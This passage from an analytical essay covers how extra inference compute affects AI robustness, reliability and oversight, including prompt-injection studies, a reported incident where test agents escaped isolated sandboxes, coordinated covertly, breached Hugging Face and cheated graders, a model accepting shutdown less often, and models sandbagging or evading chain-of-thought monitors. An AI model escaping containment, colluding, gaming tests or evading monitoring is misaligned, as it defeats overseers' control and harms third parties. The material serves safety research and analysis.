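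Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in 12 smaller open models. When they raised the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to ignoring about 75%. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues examined the reasoning instead of the final answer. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of the attacker's material fell from about 90% to below 20%. They explain this with the formula from the proposer example, since every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. This matters if the attacker can read the reasoning or if the model uses external tools while it is still thinking, but it may not matter if the reasoning stays hidden and has no effects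 of its own.

The benefit may also depend on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that test-time computation made models more robust if they were fairly robust to begin with. More test-time computation may therefore widen the gap in robustness between well-trained and badly trained models.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A model can also fail without an attacker. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models to look for tasks that show inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as a resource grows. In one task, the prompt mentioned an apple and an orange, added several irrelevant facts about probability, and asked for the number of fruits, which was always two.

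Claude Opus 4 got nearly all these questions right with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five distracting facts was about 70% in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable, and it did better with a larger reasoning budget on a version with irrelevant Python code.

Opus 4 got worse when the researchers assigned it a larger reasoning budget, which suggests that the extra reasoning caused the decline. The evidence from DeepSeek R1 is weaker because its drop appeared only when the researchers did not set the reasoning length and instead ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. A model may reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so the extra length could be a result of the error rather than its cause.

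In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included examples of students with their grades, it kept relying on study hours however long it reasoned. Longer reasoning also made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to accept being switched off, from 60% of answers to 47%, while o3's rate rose from 72% to 76%. This test used multiple-choice questions and did not measure actions, and most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

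Gema and colleagues designed their main tasks to expose failures, and accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Their results show that longer reasoning can hurt performance, but not that it usually does.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied how often models reach a correct answer and then abandon it. They cut off each chain of reasoning at every step and made the model answer immediately. The model MM-Eureka scored 72.8% on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, but would have scored 82.4% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer.

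No real system could do this, because it would have to know the right answer already. The method also gives credit for lucky guesses. A model that guessed at random three times on a question with four options would pick the correct one at least once 58% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues reply that models abandoned correct answers more often on open-ended questions (24%), where guessing rarely works, than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Simply stopping the models earlier saved computation but didn't prevent these losses.

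Different training can sometimes remove inverse scaling. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose with longer reasoning, though the best length was only about 35 to 40 tokens. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them.

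Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the stronger models of 2026. They may also not apply to other uses of test-time computation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that longer reasoning, voting among several attempts and searching over partial solutions fail in different ways.

### Erratic or systematic errors

The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. An agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into

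error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose a model's numerical answers are 3 too high on average, with a variance of 1. Its mean squared error is 9 + 1 = 10, and its error-incoherence is 10%. If a larger model is only 1 too high on average and has the same variance, its mean squared error is 2 and its error-incoherence is 50%. The larger model is more accurate, even though a larger share of its error comes from variance.

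Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more erratic on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made less erratic errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more erratic errors on the hardest questions, though that second trend was noisy.

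Harder tasks need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The long answers were much more erratic but about as accurate. When the researchers asked for more reasoning, however, errors became slightly less erratic in every model except Sonnet 4. Zaremba and colleagues found a similar pattern with attacks. A higher reasoning setting helped on average, but unusually long reasoning at a given setting was a bad sign. I therefore think unusually long reasoning that wasn't requested is better treated as a sign of unreliability than as its cause.

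More computation can reduce erratic errors directly. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias didn't change. For the larger model in the example above, averaging ten answers would reduce the error from 2 to 1.1, and no number of answers would bring it below 1. An agent that acts in the world often can't use this method, because actions such as sending an email can't be averaged.

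Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and will be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their tasks had clear correct answers. They add that if the training goal is wrong, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because only the other errors shrink.

### Does a design have to work at every scale?

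One could object that no machine works at every scale. A lift has a maximum load, and nobody calls it defective for that. Garrabrant accepts that people may have to build general agents that aren't robust to scale, as long as they realize it. A commenter on his post was not very worried about scaling down, because developers can test whether a component is well above the level below which the whole system would fail. Another doubted that full robustness is common, since properties that seem independent of scale usually hold only over some orders of magnitude.

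Demski and Garrabrant agree that a design that isn't robust to scale may still be acceptable, but they write that "you need strong reason to think you're at the right scale". Nobody can yet calculate the level of computation at which a general agent will fail, the way engineers can calculate when a lift cable will break, and tests at lower levels may give no warning. For example, in the traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues, small networks merged the car into traffic, while large ones stopped it on the ramp.

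An agent that scales with computation is also likely to end up running with more computation than people have tested it with. Suppose its developers test it with up to 100 times its current computation. If its effective compute grew tenfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the field, it would reach that limit in two years.

A designer could instead limit how hard the agent optimizes, however much computation it has. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a method called quantilization, in which the agent starts from a set of actions that people trust on average, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction f. If the scores of the trusted actions are wrong by at most c on average, the agent overestimates the value of its choice by at most c/f on average. With c = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 if the agent picks from the top 10% and 1 if it picks from the top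 1%. A faster processor doesn't change f, so the limit stays the same, but the agent gives up some of the benefit of scaling.

Someone still has to choose f. Demski and Garrabrant warn that lowering f will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. If such an agent builds a successor, it has no particular reason to give the successor the same limit.

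## Can people still check an agent whose abilities grow with computation?

Majeed can leave out assurance because his agents are outside the world they act on. In this "dualistic" setup, the agent and its environment affect each other only through a fixed channel of actions and percepts. Someone who recorded every action would know everything the agent had done to the world, and could restrict the agent by removing some of the actions available to it. Majeed acknowledges that a realistic agent would need a proper treatment of monitoring and control.

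Even a perfect channel limits only the agent's actions, not their consequences. An adviser that can only answer yes or no can still answer 20 questions in more than a million ways, some of which could lead people into serious trouble. Majeed therefore also needs the reward hypothesis, which ensures that a suitable reward exists.

### An agent inside its own environment

Demski and Garrabrant compare Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees only the screen and presses only the buttons, and nothing in the game can reach him. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any agent we could build resembles Emmy, because its computer is part of the world.

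A chess program's official actions are its moves, but it also affects the world by heating a processor, writing files and slowing down other programs on the same server. The world can change the program too, for instance when someone edits its code.

Demski and Garrabrant add that a large environment may contain other copies of the agent, which can also break the fixed channel. If one copy saves a note for its own later use and another copy finds it, the two have communicated, even though no designer connected them.

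A weak agent may never find such routes, but an agent that tries more plans is more likely to find one, just as the cleaning robot was more likely to find the plan that hid the mess.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, running them in isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately turned a shared software service into a message board and found a way onto the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find answers to their test tasks.

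Extra computation seems to have contributed to the incident. The agents that drove it had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more, but their tasks were also very hard. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent with an impossible task and a lot of computation keeps trying things, so the effect of the computation is difficult to separate from the effect of the task.

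Much of the effort didn't raise the agents' scores. Most had already got the required answer by cheating, but many continued the attack because they believed the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not do. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, but didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

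OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, and OpenAI says one of its teams saw message-board activity in late May. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review is therefore not an independent check on how OpenAI handled the signs in May.

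### What a clean test result covers

If an agent passes 1,000 representative safety tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time, but only when it runs with the same amount of computation as in the tests.

Suppose the agent fails whenever it finds a harmful plan, and that it considered 100 plans per test. The tests then covered 100,000 plans, so the chance that any one plan is harmful is probably below 0.003%. If the agent's owners later let it consider 10,000 plans per task, its failure rate could be as high as 26%.

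This calculation assumes that the larger budget only produces more plans of the same kind. If it also lets the agent complete longer or more complicated plans, the tests give no upper bound on the failure rate.

Developers can extrapolate from tests with less computation if an agent's behaviour changes predictably as computation grows. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted improvements in capability well over a limited range, but that simple laws sometimes break down. Developers also can't tell from a scaling law for capability what an agent will do with its abilities.

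More frequent tests make each extrapolation shorter. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training computation doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. If that computation grows tenfold a year, tests would be due about every three and a half months. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports short intervals with the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt. Because this ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, the assessment argues that a threefold increase might be enough to change the risks.

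However, a schedule based on training computation doesn't cover changes at test time. A user may be able to give a finished model 100 times more computation by changing a setting.

An agent may also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, warns that an agent could behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects people to have deployed it.

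People's ability to check an agent's work doesn't grow with the agent's computation. Suppose a reviewer can check 2,000 lines of code a day, which is all that the agent writes. If a faster agent writes 200,000 lines a day, the reviewer can read only 1% of them and has a 1% chance of reading the one line that contains a serious fault. Hiring 99 more reviewers would be enough to read all the code, but it wouldn't help if the code were too difficult for any of them to understand.

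### Would the design be safe with unlimited power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, proposed a way to avoid relying on estimates of an agent's ability. In the test described in Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a page he edited in 2016, designers imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. If the AI would then do something terrible, they should treat this as a bug, even if they never expect it to become so powerful. The page's analogy is a rocket whose program would make its engines explode if four planets lined up. Engineers would fix the program even if the alignment weren't due for a century.

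An agent can pass either by using unlimited power well or by noticing that something strange has happened and stopping. According to the page, it is therefore better for an agent to pause itself whenever it gains an ability nobody has approved than to rely on programmers to press a pause button in time. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected staff to pause the relevant activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of its most severe alerts is false. An agent that takes ten actions a minute could take another 300 in that time.

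The test also favours lists of permitted plans over lists of forbidden ones. Suppose an agent can think of 1,000 plans and its designers forbid 50 of them. If more computation lets it think of a million plans, it may choose among 999,950, almost all of them unexamined. If the designers had instead approved 200 plans, it would still have only those 200. It would be safer but gain much less from the extra computation.

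By this standard, the agents in the Hugging Face incident failed as soon as they began looking for a way around their restrictions, whether or not they found one. Yudkowsky accepts barriers such as an isolated computer only as a second line of defence.

One commenter on the page objected to extending the test to systems with many parts, where only one part might become all-knowing. The commenter wrote that safety in that case would be nice to have, but that such large differences in power were unlikely to go unnoticed. The reply was that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead and either limit that part or shut down.

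I think the test is more useful for finding flaws than for proving safety. It can reveal when a design depends on the agent's ignorance. But nobody can run the experiment, and the designers of a large neural network can't tell from its weights what it would do with unlimited power.

### Using AI to check AI

If human judgement doesn't grow with computation, perhaps the judgement of an AI checker can. Reward modelling already uses a trained model in place of a human judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes scalable oversight as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, one such protocol, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides which is right.

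*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as models improve. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another tries to detect it. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

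Engels and colleagues gave each model an Elo rating for each role and compared it with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they were better in both roles, but the improvement was larger for Guards. Houdinis improved faster than Guards only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

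If an agent is too strong for people or a trusted model to oversee directly, people could use nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole process works is the product of the probabilities of success at each step.

For example, suppose a Guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. If the final Houdini is 800 points more capable than the first Guard, it has a 200-point advantage over that Guard. The formula used by Engels and colleagues gives these chances of success.

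| Number of steps | Guard's advantage at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 400 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 500 | 95% | 65% |
| 16 | 550 | 96% | 52% |

Four steps are best here because fewer would leave each gap too wide and more would create too many opportunities to fail. If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

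The results were much worse when Engels and colleagues used the curves they had fitted to the four games. For a final Houdini 400 points more capable than the first Guard, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Even the Debate result is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

These figures are calculated from single games rather than measured in a working chain of overseers. They assume that the steps are independent, although a mistake at one step could make the next more likely to fail. The games were also simple, and the Houdinis were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. I put more weight on the differences between the games than on the exact percentages, because those differences suggest that the choice of protocol matters a great deal.

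Oversight also has to keep working. If it failed for 1% of new models and one failure meant permanent loss of control, the chance of staying in control would fall below half after 69 models.

### A predictor that does not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. Among other uses, it could estimate the probability that another agent's planned action would cause harm, and a filter could block the action if the estimate was too high. Bengio and colleagues intend its predictions to become more accurate with more computation, which would make the filter safer.

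Suppose an action has a 5% chance of causing harm, and the filter blocks anything with an estimated risk of 1% or more. The predictor makes its estimate by sampling theories that fit the evidence, 5% of which predict harm. If it samples 20 theories, there is a 36% chance that none predicts harm and the filter lets the action through. If it samples 200, the chance that the filter lets the action through falls to about 0.04%.

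More samples help only if the theories are good. If none of them accounts for the danger, the predictor will approve the action however many it samples. Its designers also have to define harm and find a training method that brings its estimates close to the correct probabilities without accidentally giving it a goal.

Even a predictor without goals could become part of an agent. Someone could ask it which action is most likely to make a company rich, take that action and ask again. The safety of Scientist AI therefore depends partly on how people use it.

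### Limits on computation

Governments can also use computation to decide which systems need closer scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Its provider then has extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation.

A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold.

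Osogami explains that such thresholds rest on the assumption that a small increase in training computation changes the risk only slightly. For example, if models trained with up to 10²⁴ operations have proved to be very low-risk, then a model trained with up to 10²⁵ should have an acceptably low risk, however else it differs from them. Osogami considers this assumption reasonable for standard language models, whose performance follows scaling laws, but not if a new method achieves the same capabilities with much less training.

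Test-time computation also weakens the assumption. A model with 20 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, well below the threshold. That figure is the same whether the model reasons for 100 tokens before it acts or for 100 million. In Jones's experiments with Hex, about 15 times as much search made up for a tenfold reduction in training. If a similar trade-off applied to general agents, a developer could stay far below the threshold and compensate with more computation after training.

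Regulators could also limit test-time computation, but Osogami doubts this would be enough. Researchers know less about how capabilities grow with it, and a single run can be hard to define because one agent can store its results for another to use. In the Hugging Face incident, agents pooled their discoveries and computing power across separate tests, so a limit on each agent would not have accounted for what the group could do. An agent that keeps learning can also train itself to quickly do tasks that once took long reasoning.

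Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent can take in a row without a person's involvement. Regulators could allow sequences of T actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions were very low-risk. The limit applies to what the agent does in the world rather than how it was built, but it still assumes that one more action makes little difference. Osogami also has no solution yet for agents that end up working together by chance.

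### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has required chain-of-thought monitoring in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses AI to check AI and works best when a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is harder to monitor in this way. Its system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. The card also reports, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

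According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes complete acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no evidence that it hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and stresses that most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests that instructed it to evade.

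OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could result from less misbehaviour or from weaker detection. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and monitors catch 80% of the cases, producing 80 flags. A second model with 40 flags may have misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with a detection rate of 40%. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, which makes a real improvement more likely, but the size of that improvement is harder to judge because Astra is harder to monitor.

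The reasoning of future models may be even harder to read. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing more text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were alarmed (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, 2026). Their main fear was that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, not that Astra's own reasoning had become less readable.

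Monitoring catches problems while a model is running, whereas people make a safety case beforehand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases.

The same idea could apply before a large training run. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale, checked its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. A safety case for such a run has to rely on evidence from smaller runs, because the larger model does not exist yet.

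## Is scaling with computation enough, and is it necessary?

Genewein and colleagues consider what would happen if AI systems stopped improving once they were about as capable as an ordinary person, while computing power kept growing. Developers could then run many copies of a system, each much faster than a person. If these copies together could outperform the largest human organizations, more computation would be enough to reach superintelligence, even though each copy had only about average ability.

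### A workforce of copies

Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It should also finish in about a tenth of the time.

Thirty thousand experts do 300,000 years of work in a decade. A million copies of an AI system working at human speed would do the same amount in less than four months. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who can run 1,000 copies today could run almost 16 million in three years.

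Hours of work don't measure results, though, because the copies in this scenario have ordinary ability, while the rival organization consists of experts. Human organizations also benefit from their members' different skills, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical models can gain by working together. They note that today's AI groups mostly save time by working in parallel, not by specializing. But copies can share what they learn almost instantly, and an AI manager could talk to every worker.

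Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that billions of such copies, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not be superintelligent. They see the central question as whether scaling can continue for long enough. Falling costs would help. If the cost of a fixed workload drops fourfold a year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

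Progress may also get harder. Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, which is much faster than training that many people. But this would only increase the amount of thinking, and the researchers would still need data and experiments.

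### When the text runs out

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text for pretraining later this decade. Models can generate more text, but a model that simply trains on its own output may stop improving or even get worse. Suppose a model uses a rare but correct method in 1% of its answers. If its successor learns from 100 of those answers, there is a 37% chance that none uses the method, and the successor may never learn it.

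Developers can avoid this by using computation to find better answers. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If a checker picks out the correct solution, the next model can learn from it. AlphaZero improves similarly, by training its network on the results of its search.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake". Any program that generates data describes a world far smaller than the real one, and he doubts that it could reveal, for example, what another person is thinking. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. To build a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, experts would first have to work out what data to generate.

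Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that a model's loss can show which data helps. She also pointed to newer self-driving car companies, many of which trained their systems mainly in simulation and then adapted them to real roads. Javed replied that engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match reality. He wants agents to learn their own simulators from experience, so that they can make the corrections themselves.

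Both sides accept that a simulator can turn computation into useful experience, but they disagree about how to keep the simulator accurate. The answer depends on the subject. In mathematics and much of programming, developers can generate nearly unlimited training data because a computer can check the results, but no program can check a claim about what someone is thinking.

### Experiments take time

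Correcting a simulator requires measurements, and many measurements take time that a faster processor can't shorten. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. If computation makes the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes just over two years. Making the thinking a million times faster would save only about one more month.

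Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally likely to explain how a material behaves, and each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer after a day. An agent that tests the rules one by one needs about 500 days on average. An agent that works out what every rule predicts may be able to rule out half of the remaining rules each day, and it would then finish in ten days. However fast its processor, it can't always manage with nine experiments, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 rules. (It might run all ten on the same day if it had ten laboratories.)

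Genewein and colleagues list limits on the speed of research outside a computer, including the rates of chemical reactions and the time it takes to manufacture better chips. Living organisms and the weather are also too complex to simulate precisely for long. Computation can therefore make research much faster, but how much faster varies greatly between fields.

### Can a model form a new concept?

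The ten experiments can identify the right rule only if it is among the 1,000 candidates. Genewein and colleagues discuss co-author Alexander Lerchner's hypothesis that AI systems may be unable to add fundamentally new candidates. According to this "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, systems that learn mainly from human text can recombine human concepts but may not form new ones.

To illustrate it, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. But nobody living before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and measurements, and the imagined model has no chance to do that work. The example therefore doesn't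 show whether the model would fail because it can't form new concepts or because it lacks time and experiments.

Lerchner's wider argument, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), concerns consciousness. He argues that symbolic computation is a description rather than an intrinsic physical process, and that the description depends on an experiencing agent who divides continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states. For instance, someone has to decide that a voltage above a certain level counts as a 1. He concludes that AI can simulate consciousness but not have it. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy* replies that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

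Even if this argument were correct, it would not establish a limit on what machines can do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, describes his main target as the claim that machines can be conscious. A machine without experiences might still discover a variable that improves its predictions.

A simple program can already do something like this. *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) describes a learning agent that forms abstract concepts and uses them to apply old knowledge to new experiences. Suppose an agent performs 20 tests on each of 100 objects, such as whether the object sinks a toy boat or tips a scale. It could store all 2,000 results. But if they all depend on one hidden quantity with ten levels, it could instead store one level for each object and a table of 200 predictions, or 300 numbers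 in total. The agent might then need only one well-chosen test of a new object to predict many of the other results. It would have found something like weight without being given the concept.

A defender of the barrier could reply that people had already divided the world into objects and tests. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly distinguishes combining existing concepts from inventing new basic ones, and argues that open-ended intelligence needs both. Recent mathematical results don't settle the matter, because a new proof may use only existing concepts. This applies to the AI-generated proof that Genewein and colleagues mention, which concerns a version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

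Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of AI systems might still reach superintelligence while each system stayed at about human level. Removing the barrier may require a different kind of system, one that forms concepts from raw sensor data and tests them against the physical world. The speed of those tests might then limit progress.

### Language models that stop learning

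Sutton objects that language models learn from the wrong source and then stop learning. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued that these models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer to restart a router, and restarting it doesn't help. An agent that learned from experience would lower its estimate of how well this advice works. But a language model's weights stay the same, so the next customer is likely to get the same advice.

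He also said that language models have no goal beyond imitation. Without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

Patel replied that a model could hardly imitate trillions of words without learning a good deal about the world. Models also notice mistakes partway through a calculation and start again with a different method, which looks like learning from what has just happened. Reinforcement learning can also give them a goal. A model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad presumably had the goal of solving the problems.

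Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case. A model can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. The distinction is fair, but in making it Sutton gives up the claim that language models can't have goals.

Patel's best argument was that a language model could be the starting point for an agent that learns from experience. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. An agent that starts with human knowledge may succeed once in 100 attempts, while one that starts with nothing may never succeed. Sutton answered, much as he had in his essay, that human knowledge needn't do harm but in practice always has. He speculated that researchers become attached to it. Later in the interview, he said that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70.

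The disagreement had narrowed by the time of the Sequoia Capital interview in 2026. Javed said that he and Sutton don't object to pretraining, only to stopping learning afterwards. When the hosts mentioned Cursor, a programming tool that updates its autocomplete model with data from its users, he accepted it as an example of continual learning. But Cursor combines many users' data into one update, so an individual can't teach their own copy something specific.

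A model can keep some new information in its context, the text it reads before answering. If a job produces 50,000 tokens of notes a day and the context holds a million, the context fills up after 20 days, and the model then has to summarize, discard or look up older notes. More computation may allow a longer context, but it doesn't turn the notes into skills.

Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, also considers language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system should learn from video and other sensory data to predict the effects of its actions, and that these predictions should leave out irrelevant detail.

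Sutton and LeCun both object to the design that developers are scaling, not to scaling itself. Sutton expects agents that learn from experience to scale better than language models do.

### Chollet's alternative and the ARC-AGI record

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. He argues that high performance is the wrong measure. Suppose two agents start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. By this definition, the first is more intelligent.

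More computation can still raise efficiency in Chollet's sense, though it doesn't have to. In the example with 1,000 rules, an agent that computed more before each experiment needed ten experiments instead of about 500.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmark to test this kind of intelligence. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2024), in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, reported that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, so years of building larger language models had made little difference to scores.

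OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The extra computation roughly halved the failure rate but was extremely expensive. Better models later scored higher for much less money. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. These results support Chollet's view that enlarging a model is not enough. They are also evidence that computation matters, because the method that finally worked could use more of it.

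In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends partly on how many actions the player needs compared with people. People can solve every game. The foundation published the following scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

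| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context. Both scores come from the same day, so the 37-point gap isn't progress over time. It also doesn't isolate the effect of extra computation, because the software changed.

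The results weaken the strongest version of Sutton's criticism, because a model that plays an unfamiliar game well has to use what happened after its earlier moves, even if its weights never change. The results don't address his complaint that the model keeps nothing in its weights for the next game.

Benchmark scores are weaker evidence that a model meets Chollet's definition than they may seem, because they don't show how much the model has trained on similar games. An agent that practised on a million such games could learn the next one quickly without being an efficient learner overall. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

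### Intelligence under limited resources

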